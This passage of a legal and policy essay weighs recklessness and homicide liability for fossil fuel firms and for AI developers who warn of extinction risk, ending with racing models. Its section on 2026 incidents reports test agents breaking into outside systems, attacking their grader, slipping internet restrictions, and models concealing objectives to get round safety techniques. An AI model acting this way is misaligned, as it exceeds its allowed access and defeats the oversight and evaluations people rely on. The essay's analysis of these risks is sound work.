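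This answers the defence but not the objection, because the prosecution must still prove that the risk was unjustifiable, and the benefits of fossil fuels are enormous. The article says that states would be foolish to try to end fossil fuel use overnight. If stopping all sales tomorrow would do more harm than good, at least some of today's sales are justified. The companies' denial cannot be justified this way, because misinforming people produced none of these benefits.

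The companies could add that selling fuel is legal, and that governments regulated the industry, subsidized it and leased it land. But a defendant who relies on official approval must show that an official misled him into thinking his conduct was lawful. No official told the companies that they could lawfully cause deaths. The article compares the industry to driving, which governments license and subsidize even though reckless driving is a crime.

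The comparison with driving is weak because a driver can obey the law by driving carefully, while a barrel of oil warms the planet by about the same amount however carefully a company sells it. A legislature that understands the danger and still permits the sale has decided on the public's behalf to accept the risk. But that permission offers little defense to a company that misled the legislature about the danger.

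Cowboy State Daily, a Wyoming news site, reports another objection to the article proposing the charges, which is that it omits a 98 percent fall in deaths from climate-related disasters since 1920. The fall shows how much wealth and good forecasting protect people, and cheap energy contributed to both. But it doesn't rule out deaths caused by warming, or clear anyone responsible for them.

The other objection is that the article relies on RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions that some climate experts call implausible. The article cites an estimate that extreme temperatures would kill more than four million people a year by 2100 in that scenario, but it also says the world is on course for about 2.7°C of warming, which is much less. In another study it cites, annual heat deaths in the United States rise from 12,000 to 109,000 with high emissions and to 48,000 with moderate ones. The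 choice of scenario affects how bad the future is expected to be, but it hardly affects a homicide charge, which can only concern people who have already died.

### Climate change as an extinction risk

Even four million deaths a year would be less than 0.1% of the world's population. Warming would have to cause something far worse than present heatwaves and storms to lead to extinction, such as a worldwide collapse of farming from which nobody recovered.

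In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues asked whether climate change could lead to worldwide collapse or eventual extinction, and called the topic dangerously underexplored. They did not estimate a probability. Toby Ord's rough judgment in *The Precipice* (2020) was that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. That includes a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower.

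The industry's papers don't show that it expected human extinction. A 1982 summary written for the API mentioned "serious consequences" for human survival, but Exxon documents from 1980 and 1982 reported that scientists at a workshop thought the problem "not as significant to mankind as a nuclear holocaust or world famine". An executive who read these documents might have consciously risked killing a great many people without considering that everyone might die.

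### Small shares of a large harm

Contributors to climate change cannot excuse themselves by saying that the world would be almost the same without any one of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that shows why. A thousand torturers each press a button that raises the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly because he knows that their acts together do great harm.

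Climate change may also do some of its damage suddenly, when warming passes a threshold and an ice sheet begins an unstoppable collapse. Only the contribution that crosses the threshold then makes a difference. Since nobody knows where the threshold is, a company responsible for 2 percent of the emissions has about a 2 percent chance of making that contribution, so its expected harm is still about 2 percent of the total.

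Contributors can therefore be compared by how many deaths they are expected to cause. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. He assumed more than 4°C of warming, so the true number of deaths may be much lower. At that rate, a typical American car, which emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, causes about one death per thousand years of driving. A company whose fuel emits 500 million tonnes a year causes about 113,000 deaths with each year's sales. Even the driver's share isn't trivial, since American road accidents kill only about one person per 6,000 years of driving.

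Some deaths appear in both calculations because the company sells the fuel that the driver burns. This is not a mistake, because blame for a death isn't a fixed amount to be divided. Two robbers who kill a guard together, for example, are each guilty of the whole killing. A contributor's share matters because it determines how large a risk he took, which a court must then weigh against his reasons and his knowledge. Most drivers have never heard of Bressler's estimate, and many have no other way to get to work. The company knew more, had more choice about what to sell and, if the allegations are true, tried to keep the driver ignorant. It is therefore more to blame for each tonne, and it also supplied many more tonnes.

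The same arithmetic applies to extinction. If climate change had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, that would come to eight million expected deaths. A company responsible for 2 percent of that risk would account for a 1-in-50,000 chance of extinction, or 160,000 expected deaths. That risk would be substantial even though other companies had contributed the remaining 98 percent.

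### What a company knows and who answers for it

American courts have convicted companies of crimes, including homicide, for more than a century. In federal cases, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits the crime while doing his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code is stricter for most serious crimes, requiring that the board or a senior manager authorized the crime, took part in it or recklessly tolerated it. Black's warning to Exxon's Management Committee is therefore especially valuable to a prosecutor, because it shows awareness at the top of the company.

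Often the knowledge is scattered. A company's scientists may understand a danger that its sales managers have never heard of. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. That may work where the law only requires a company to know certain facts, but it is a strange way to prove recklessness. If nobody in the company both saw the risk and decided to go on, then nobody consciously disregarded it. (Managers who deliberately kept the scientists' findings from themselves might be wilfully blind.)

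Knowledge can also be divided between earlier and later managers. Few of the executives who heard the warnings of the 1970s can still be working, and it isn't obvious that what they knew can still be attributed to their companies. This hardly matters for fossil fuel companies, because later executives had newer and better research.

Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 avoids the problem. A jury asks whether the way an organization managed its activities caused a death and grossly breached its duty of care, with senior managers playing a substantial part in the breach. It doesn't have to find a guilty state of mind in any one person. This seems better than the American approach for conduct that might endanger everyone, because a company gains no advantage by keeping its scientists and managers apart.

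A company can't go to prison, and its guilt doesn't make its officers guilty. An officer is guilty only if they personally contributed to the death with the required state of mind. BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, and paid $4 billion in criminal fines and penalties. Prosecutors also charged two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. The Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire and was fined $3.5 million.

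Prosecutors have sometimes won homicide convictions against the people who run a company. In 1985 an Illinois judge convicted three managers of murder after a worker at their plant died from cyanide fumes. An appeal court overturned the verdicts, and the men later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. But they had run a single plant where anyone could smell the fumes. It would be far harder to show that one oil executive's decisions killed a particular person decades later.

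Arkush and Braman would use the threat of conviction to obtain settlements that turn the companies into public benefit corporations, which must consider the public interest as well as profit. Imprisoning executives is not a main aim. The companies would then wind down fossil fuels as fast as they could without hurting the public. Arkush and Braman's model is a settlement proposed for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. Such settlements may well save more lives than prison sentences would. But they fit awkwardly with a murder charge, because the executives who chose to mislead the public would lose nothing, and their successors would have little personal reason to behave differently.

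### Prosecutors and courts since 2024

No American prosecutor had charged a fossil fuel company with homicide over climate deaths when the article appeared. Its authors have presented the idea at law schools and to prosecutors, and one author says in TRAILS's *‘Climate homicide’* that the prosecutors are "at least listening and curious". In July 2026 The New Republic still described prosecutors as an untapped group who might join in. John Coffee, a corporate law expert at Columbia University, told Inside Climate News that he did not believe homicide charges against the major oil companies were appropriate or could be sustained.

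In France, a group of organizations went to prosecutors and accused the oil company TotalEnergies of "climaticide". In May 2024, other campaigners filed a criminal complaint in Paris against the company's directors and main shareholders, alleging involuntary manslaughter and other crimes. Such a complaint asks the authorities to investigate but is not itself a charge.

The closest American case is civil. On 28 June 2021, the hottest day ever recorded in Washington State, Juliana Leon was driving home from a doctor's appointment in Seattle. The Center for Climate Integrity's *First Wrongful Death Climate Case Against Big Oil Wins Major Rulings* recounts that someone later found her unresponsive in her car with the windows down. The medical examiner attributed her death to overheating. In 2025 her daughter Misti sued Exxon, BP, Chevron, Shell and other companies for failing to warn the public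 and deceptive advertising.

A state judge refused to dismiss the case on 8 July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death*). The companies had argued that the suit was really an attempt to regulate emissions, which is a matter for federal law. The judge replied that it concerned "a single individual" and one weather event. She removed ConocoPhillips from the case but allowed Leon to amend her complaint against it. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the companies deceived anyone or caused the death. Leon needs to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a prosecutor would have to meet.

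Nearly 40 other climate suits against oil companies are pending in the United States, according to Mother Jones' *Big Oil Is Getting Sued for Heat Deaths* (2026). At least five have reached discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence that could include documents prosecutors would want. Some judges are waiting for the US Supreme Court, which was due to consider a suit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, in the autumn of 2026.

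Several states, including Utah, Iowa and Louisiana, have passed laws that shield fossil fuel companies from lawsuits over greenhouse gases, and Republicans in Congress have proposed a national version. The New Republic reports that the latest draft from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, would also protect the companies from criminal charges.

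## AI developers who say their work could end humanity

Several heads of leading AI companies have said openly that the technology they are building might kill everyone. A prosecutor could use these statements as evidence that they knew of the risk. Fossil fuel companies, by contrast, publicly denied a danger that their own scientists had described to them in private.

### What the developers have said

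In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be a worldwide priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories.

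The statement gives no probability, but Amodei has given one of 10 to 25 percent. It isn't entirely clear what the figure refers to. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with him, describes it as the chance that civilization collapses, which some people might survive. According to Huxiu, Amodei said that Anthropic's precautions reduce the risk but can't eliminate it.

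On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reprints his post). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *The State of AI* quotes him as saying that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

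Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, whose company makes rival models, wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). But in a CNN interview that weekend, Amodei avoided giving a number. He said there was some chance of things going wrong, but that it was "not all that high", according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* Anthropic's prospectus for its first public sale of shares, published on 26 October, warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

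### The risk that one company adds

The percentages are estimates for AI as a whole. They cover every developer in every country, and misuse by criminals and governments as well as accidents. Recklessness concerns the risk from the defendant's own conduct, which for a single company is

*added risk* = *P*(catastrophe if it continues) − *P*(catastrophe if it stops).

The risk that one company adds can be far smaller than the total risk from AI, and it can even be negative. Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. If that works, the world might be safer with Anthropic than without it, even if AI has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. So he could give a high estimate of the risk from AI and sincerely believe that his own company reduces it.

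That belief is harder to reconcile with the company's plans. Amodei warns in his essay that AI systems which build their own successors could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that developers must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making this kind of self-improvement the core of the business.

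A small added risk wouldn't excuse a company, for the same reason that a small share of emissions doesn't excuse an oil company. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, and one developer accounts for a hundredth of that risk, its work causes eight million expected deaths.

### Whether public statements prove awareness

Someone can say that AI might kill everyone without believing it. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has done Anthropic little harm and has helped distinguish it from competitors. Amodei told CNN that he used to give probabilities because they were an easy way to express himself.

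The prospectus is harder to dismiss as loose talk, because the company's officers and directors sign it and investors can sue over false statements in it. But investors can also sue over dangers it leaves out, so lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says such sprawling lists are common. A warning in such a list doesn't show how likely the directors think the danger is. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger.

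Its more specific passages are better evidence. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company adds that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Because these passages describe problems with the company's own products, a director who had read them could hardly say later that he had never considered the possibility of losing control of a model, though he could still say that he hadn't expected anyone to die.

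On CNN, Amodei objected that a figure like 10 percent makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". He preferred to say that the chance of disaster is very low if the industry takes the right path and higher if it takes the wrong one. This may be a better way to decide what to do, but it doesn't remove the risk. If the industry has an even chance of taking the right path, and the chance of disaster is 1 percent on that path and 25 percent on the other, the overall chance is 13 percent, and no single company controls which path the others take.

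Amodei also writes in his essay that "building it too fast is reckless", and in the next paragraph that the industry must slow down. He presumably meant "reckless" in its everyday sense, but a person who has publicly called the present pace dangerous can't easily claim to be unaware of the danger.

In Germany he could reply that he trusts developers to overcome it. The judges in the Berlin racing case asked what the driver's trust was based on, and a court could ask the same here. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan would weaken the defence. So would Amodei's statement in his essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside the models.

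### Whether the risk is substantial or only speculative

Other people's estimates are mostly lower than the developers', but they are not tiny.

| Who | Outcome | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with good forecasting records, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 5% |
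| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Amodei | Destruction of humanity, or collapse of civilization | 10–25% |

The first two rows are median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The third is the median from a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Both groups answered before today's systems existed. Even the lowest figure amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, so the risk is substantial if any of these numbers is roughly right.

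Sceptics deny that the numbers mean anything. According to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told *The Guardian* that such claims are unscientific because nobody can prove or disprove them. Amodei made a similar complaint in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, criticizing people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" (Amodei, 2026).

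Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figures. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a frequency, and a researcher who says 10 percent may have no better grounds for it than for 2 percent. But this doesn't show that the probability is small. And an executive who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction is not innocent just because other people think he is foolish. If the sceptics are right, he is willing to run a risk that does not exist, as Compton may have been at Trinity.

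Germany's Constitutional Court required a coherent account of how a collider might destroy the Earth, and critics of AI developers can offer one for AI. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell several stories in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone. In one, robots gradually take over the economy and politics. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and people starve although nobody meant to kill them. This story provides the kind of mechanism the court required, but it isn't evidence of how likely the outcome is. Its timeline also already looks too fast, with humanoid robots becoming commonplace from 2027.

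An older objection is that the developers' behaviour shows they don't believe what they say. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that if industry leaders thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. They inferred that most signatories of the 2023 statement believed the danger was a long way off. That was a fair inference in 2023, and would have been a reasonable defence for a developer. The defence is less reasonable now that Hubinger is talking about the next decade. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

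If some sceptics are right, catastrophe is less likely, but a developer who caused one would have a weaker defence. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, called this absurd and said he couldn't see how it would happen without flagrant negligence by the developers. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor, said AI is a tool and the responsibility lies with people.

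### The benefits and the cost of waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and make the world much richer. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The benefits he predicts would reach many people besides the companies' shareholders, and they distinguish AI from the game in Russell's comparison with Russian roulette.

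But Amodei describes a safer way to get the same benefits. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". During the delay, people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would let 60 million people die, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. The delay would therefore save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

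That is a generous estimate of what AI could do, since no drug prevents every death. Even so, lowering the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent would be enough to justify the year's delay. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.38 percent would reach the opposite conclusion, unless they assumed smaller medical benefits or also counted future generations. So the developers' present speed is harder to justify on their own estimates than on most outsiders' estimates.

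The calculation assumes that everyone slows down. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would still deliver many of the cures and create much of the danger. Amodei also told CNN that going too slowly would leave "the wrong people" in charge of the technology.

Learned Hand's formula works in civil cases partly because a defendant who gets the weighing wrong has to pay for the damage. This is another reason not to leave the weighing to AI companies, since a company that got it wrong could not pay, while its shareholders would keep the profits if it was right. According to the prospectus, even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei listed "AI companies themselves" among the technology's dangers, and called this an awkward thing for the head of one to say.

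### What a law-abiding developer would do

The Model Penal Code's last test of recklessness is whether the conduct grossly deviates from that of a law-abiding person. If a court compared an AI company only with its competitors, the company might not seem to deviate. Judge Learned Hand addressed a similar problem in a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners provided radios, but Hand held that this was no defence, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

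The developers have suggested some precautions. Amodei wants each company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has promised evaluators desks, badges and laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), and Altman has said OpenAI will do the same. Amodei also says companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and have outsiders confirm that they have. A developer who has publicly recommended a precaution will find it hard to argue later that no reasonable company would have taken it.

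Anthropic has sometimes accepted losses for safety. Huxiu reports, for example, that it lost business by holding back Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. But Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning is honest, but continuing development after this had happened would be much closer to a gross deviation, because the company would no longer know what risk it was taking. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a promise to use outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but to slow down only if the whole industry agrees to do the same.

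### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the testing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had also broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests.

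A Californian murder case shows how earlier incidents affect what a person can claim not to have foreseen. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes how Marjorie Knoller kept two large, aggressive dogs that killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, including a bite, and Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle and train the dogs. She admitted she wasn't strong enough to control them. The trial judge thought murder required her to have known that a death was highly probable. California's Supreme Court disagreed, and held that it was enough if she knew she was endangering someone's life.

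After July, no developer can plausibly say it never imagined its agents might attack outsiders during a test. That includes OpenAI's competitors, which could read the reports. Amodei says every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

However, a warning about one kind of harm isn't necessarily a warning about another. Knoller's dogs had already bitten people, whereas the agents had attacked only computers. Amodei has publicly connected the two kinds of harm by arguing that a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could have caused catastrophic damage. Someone who accepts that argument knows that the next incident may endanger lives, while someone who has considered it and honestly rejects it may be only negligent.

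The companies' reactions are evidence in their favour, because Knoller did nothing. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, another OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, and the company said it would pause most work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

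A prosecutor could use the same events against the companies, because they show that the companies can stop and that carrying on at other times is a choice. The September incident also happened after OpenAI had paused, strengthened its controls and resumed, which makes the next set of controls harder to trust. It would still be perverse to treat a company that investigates and publishes its failures as worse than one that hides them, because the reports that prove what the company knew also help others avoid the same mistake.

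### Whether existing law applies

American prosecutors have seldom held technology makers criminally responsible for deaths. Just Security recounts that Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the flaw and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber.

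A charge of reckless endangerment wouldn't require a death. The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. As worded, this could cover training a dangerous AI system. New York has a similar offence, but California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no general one. Prosecutors mostly use such laws for familiar dangers like gunfire and car chases, and a judge might regard an AI catastrophe as too speculative. The collider lawsuits failed partly for that reason, but the judges in those cases were deciding whether a private person could sue, a question that doesn't arise when a prosecutor brings charges.

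Public nuisance may be a better fit. An American state can ask a court to stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety, and it usually doesn't have to prove recklessness. It would still have to persuade the judge that the threat was real and close enough to justify an order. In England public nuisance is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and a 2022 statute extends it to people who recklessly create a *risk* of serious harm to the public. The statute allows a defence of reasonable excuse, so a trial of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would probably depend on the benefits of AI and the precautions the company had taken.

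The law is weaker against developers when somebody else uses their AI to kill. Critch and Tsimerman sort their imagined catastrophes by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. In the first three cases, prosecutors might want to charge the developer with helping. But aiding a crime generally requires acting with the purpose of making it succeed, and Just Security concludes that knowing about a customer's crimes and being indifferent to them is not enough. The US government dropped its case against FedEx for shipping illegal drugs for online pharmacies, which the company had treated like any other customers. A developer that sells everyone the same model would argue that it had done the same. A prosecutor could still charge the developer with recklessness in releasing the model, but would have to show that the killer's choice didn't break the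 chain of causation. Florida's attorney general is testing how far the law reaches by criminally investigating OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in planning a shooting that killed two people.

Legislators have so far preferred disclosure to criminal penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation without proving intention or recklessness. A developer's state of mind matters mainly when it has made a misleading statement about these risks, because the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Act doesn't forbid a developer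 to take a catastrophic risk that it has honestly disclosed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and civil penalties.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a duty under international law to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They derive it from the human right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before preventing irreversible harm. States disagree about whether that principle binds them all. Even if it does, the duty falls on governments, so a company that took the risk would not itself breach it.

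## Racing to build a dangerous technology first

People who build something dangerous often say that somebody worse would build it if they didn't. If that is true, building it first may be the lesser evil, and a risk that would otherwise be reckless may be justified. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project for this reason, and AI companies make a similar argument today.

### The race against a German bomb

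In June 1942 Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists were as good as his own. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort to be a priority.

The Allies learned this only gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while any evidence suggested otherwise. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that inspected captured laboratories and papers, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Allies confirmed this the next spring, when they captured the German physicists.

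By then Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had left. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying that he had long been unhappy about the work but carried on in case the Germans found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, and sailed for England on Christmas Eve. He was apparently the only scientist to leave for that reason.

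*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some said that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Saving lives was a serious reason, but it had nothing to do with a race, since Japan wasn't close to having a bomb.

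Rotblat also recalled Groves, the head of the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down forty years later and didn't vouch for the exact words. If he remembered the meaning correctly, Groves already had a reason to continue that didn't depend on Germany.

The race against Germany could justify work on the atomic bomb only while Germany might be building one too, so anyone who relied on that justification had to keep checking whether it still held. Groves wanted proof that there was no German bomb, which nobody could supply until Germany had lost the war. If such proof is required before stopping, a race can justify almost anything while the rival keeps its work secret.

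### The choice-of-evils defence

The law's version of the lesser-evil argument is the choice-of-evils defence in section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code. The defendant must have believed that the conduct was necessary to avoid a harm to themselves or someone else. That harm must also be greater than the one the law they broke is meant to prevent. According to *§ 22.05. Model Penal Code*, the judge or jury decides which harm was greater, so a defendant can't rely on their own opinion that losing a race would have been worse. The defence also fails if the legislature has plainly ruled it out.

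Under a further clause, which *Justification* reprints, someone who negligently helped to create their own emergency loses the defence to crimes of negligence, and someone who did so recklessly loses it to crimes of recklessness as well. The same applies to someone who was negligent or reckless in judging whether their conduct was necessary.

Suppose the microbiologist carelessly spills a lethal organism, then seals the building to protect the town, knowing that a colleague inside will die. The defence could clear her of murder, because she sacrificed one person to save many, but not of negligent homicide, because her own negligence forced her to make that choice.

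This clause is a serious obstacle for anyone who races. If a company killed people while rushing to beat a rival, prosecutors would most likely charge it with a crime of recklessness. The company couldn't use the defence against that charge if it had recklessly helped to start the race or recklessly assumed that the rival would go ahead regardless.

Hoffheimer finds in *Codifying Necessity* that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence, and calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere". Delaware's statute, as quoted in PocketLaw's *Justification*, covers only an emergency that arose "through no fault of the defendant". A company that had been racing for years could hardly claim that the race arose through no fault of its own.

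Without the defence, a company could still argue, as an oil company could, that the risk was justified. The jury would then have to decide whether racing made people safer.

### Lesser evils and replaceable people

In philosophy, a lesser-evil justification permits someone to harm an innocent person because doing so prevents a much greater harm to others. The usual example is turning a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. The victim still has a right not to be killed, but the good achieved outweighs that right.

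Helen Frowe argued in a 2018 paper on the trolley case that anyone with such a justification is ordinarily required to act on it. If she is right, a company that is justified in racing must race even at some loss to itself, unless the loss would be too great. It can't treat racing as optional and race only when doing so is profitable.

A race that threatens everyone differs from the trolley case because the people a company endangers by entering are the same people it might save. If its entry lowers the chance of extinction from 20 percent to 18 percent, everyone is a little safer and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. This makes the argument for entering easier to accept, if the figures are right.

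Some people would object even then, because the company might be the one that kills everyone. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams thought George shouldn't consider only the outcome, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But George would mainly be risking his own integrity by taking the job. If refusing made the deaths of eight billion people more likely, his integrity would be a weak reason to refuse.

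Jonathan Glover discussed a similar scientist in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did his research, but says someone equally able would do it if he didn't. Glover took this excuse seriously but thought people who use it often overlook side effects, such as the example they set. A resignation may encourage others to resign, and a new recruit makes the work look respectable. Rotblat's departure had no such effect at the time because the security officers at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

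### When joining a race lowers the risk

Suppose that a rival working alone has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction. A more careful company is thinking of joining the race. If it does, the rival will hurry. The chance of extinction will then be 15 percent if the newcomer wins and 25 percent if the rival wins. If *q* is the newcomer's chance of winning, the total risk is

*q* × 15% + (1 − *q*) × 25%.

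If the newcomer and its rival are equally likely to win, the total risk of extinction is 20 percent, so joining the race does not reduce it, even though the newcomer is more careful. If the newcomer's chance of winning is 70 percent, the total falls to 18 percent, which means 160 million fewer expected deaths. That 18 percent includes a 10.5 percent chance that the newcomer itself destroys humanity and a 7.5 percent chance that the rival does.

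All this assumes that the rival would have raced anyway. If the chance of that was only 60 percent, and nobody else would have built the technology, the risk without the newcomer was 60 percent of 20 percent, or 12 percent. The table shows how much joining changes the risk in each case.

| Newcomer's chance of winning | Total risk if it joins | Change if the rival was certain to race | Change if the rival was 60% likely to race |
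| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | none | 8 points higher |
| 70% | 18% | 2 points lower | 6 points higher |
| 100% | 15% | 5 points lower | 3 points higher |

In the last column, joining raises the risk even if the newcomer is sure to win. With a 70 percent chance of winning, the newcomer has to be more than 90 percent sure that the rival would have raced without it. Compton's belief about the Germans in 1942 would probably not have met that test, though he could have replied that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was much more dangerous than an American one.

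The result also depends on how careful the newcomer really is. If its system is as dangerous as the rival's would have been without a race, with a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and it has a 70 percent chance of finishing first, then joining raises the total risk from 20 to 21.5 percent. People tend to think well of their own precautions, and if five companies each join because they believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong.

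### How racers endanger one another

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published "Racing to the Precipice", a game-theoretic model of what happens when everybody in a race reasons this way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes the model. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Each team also has a level of "enmity" towards the others, meaning how much worse it thinks a rival's safe victory would be than its own.

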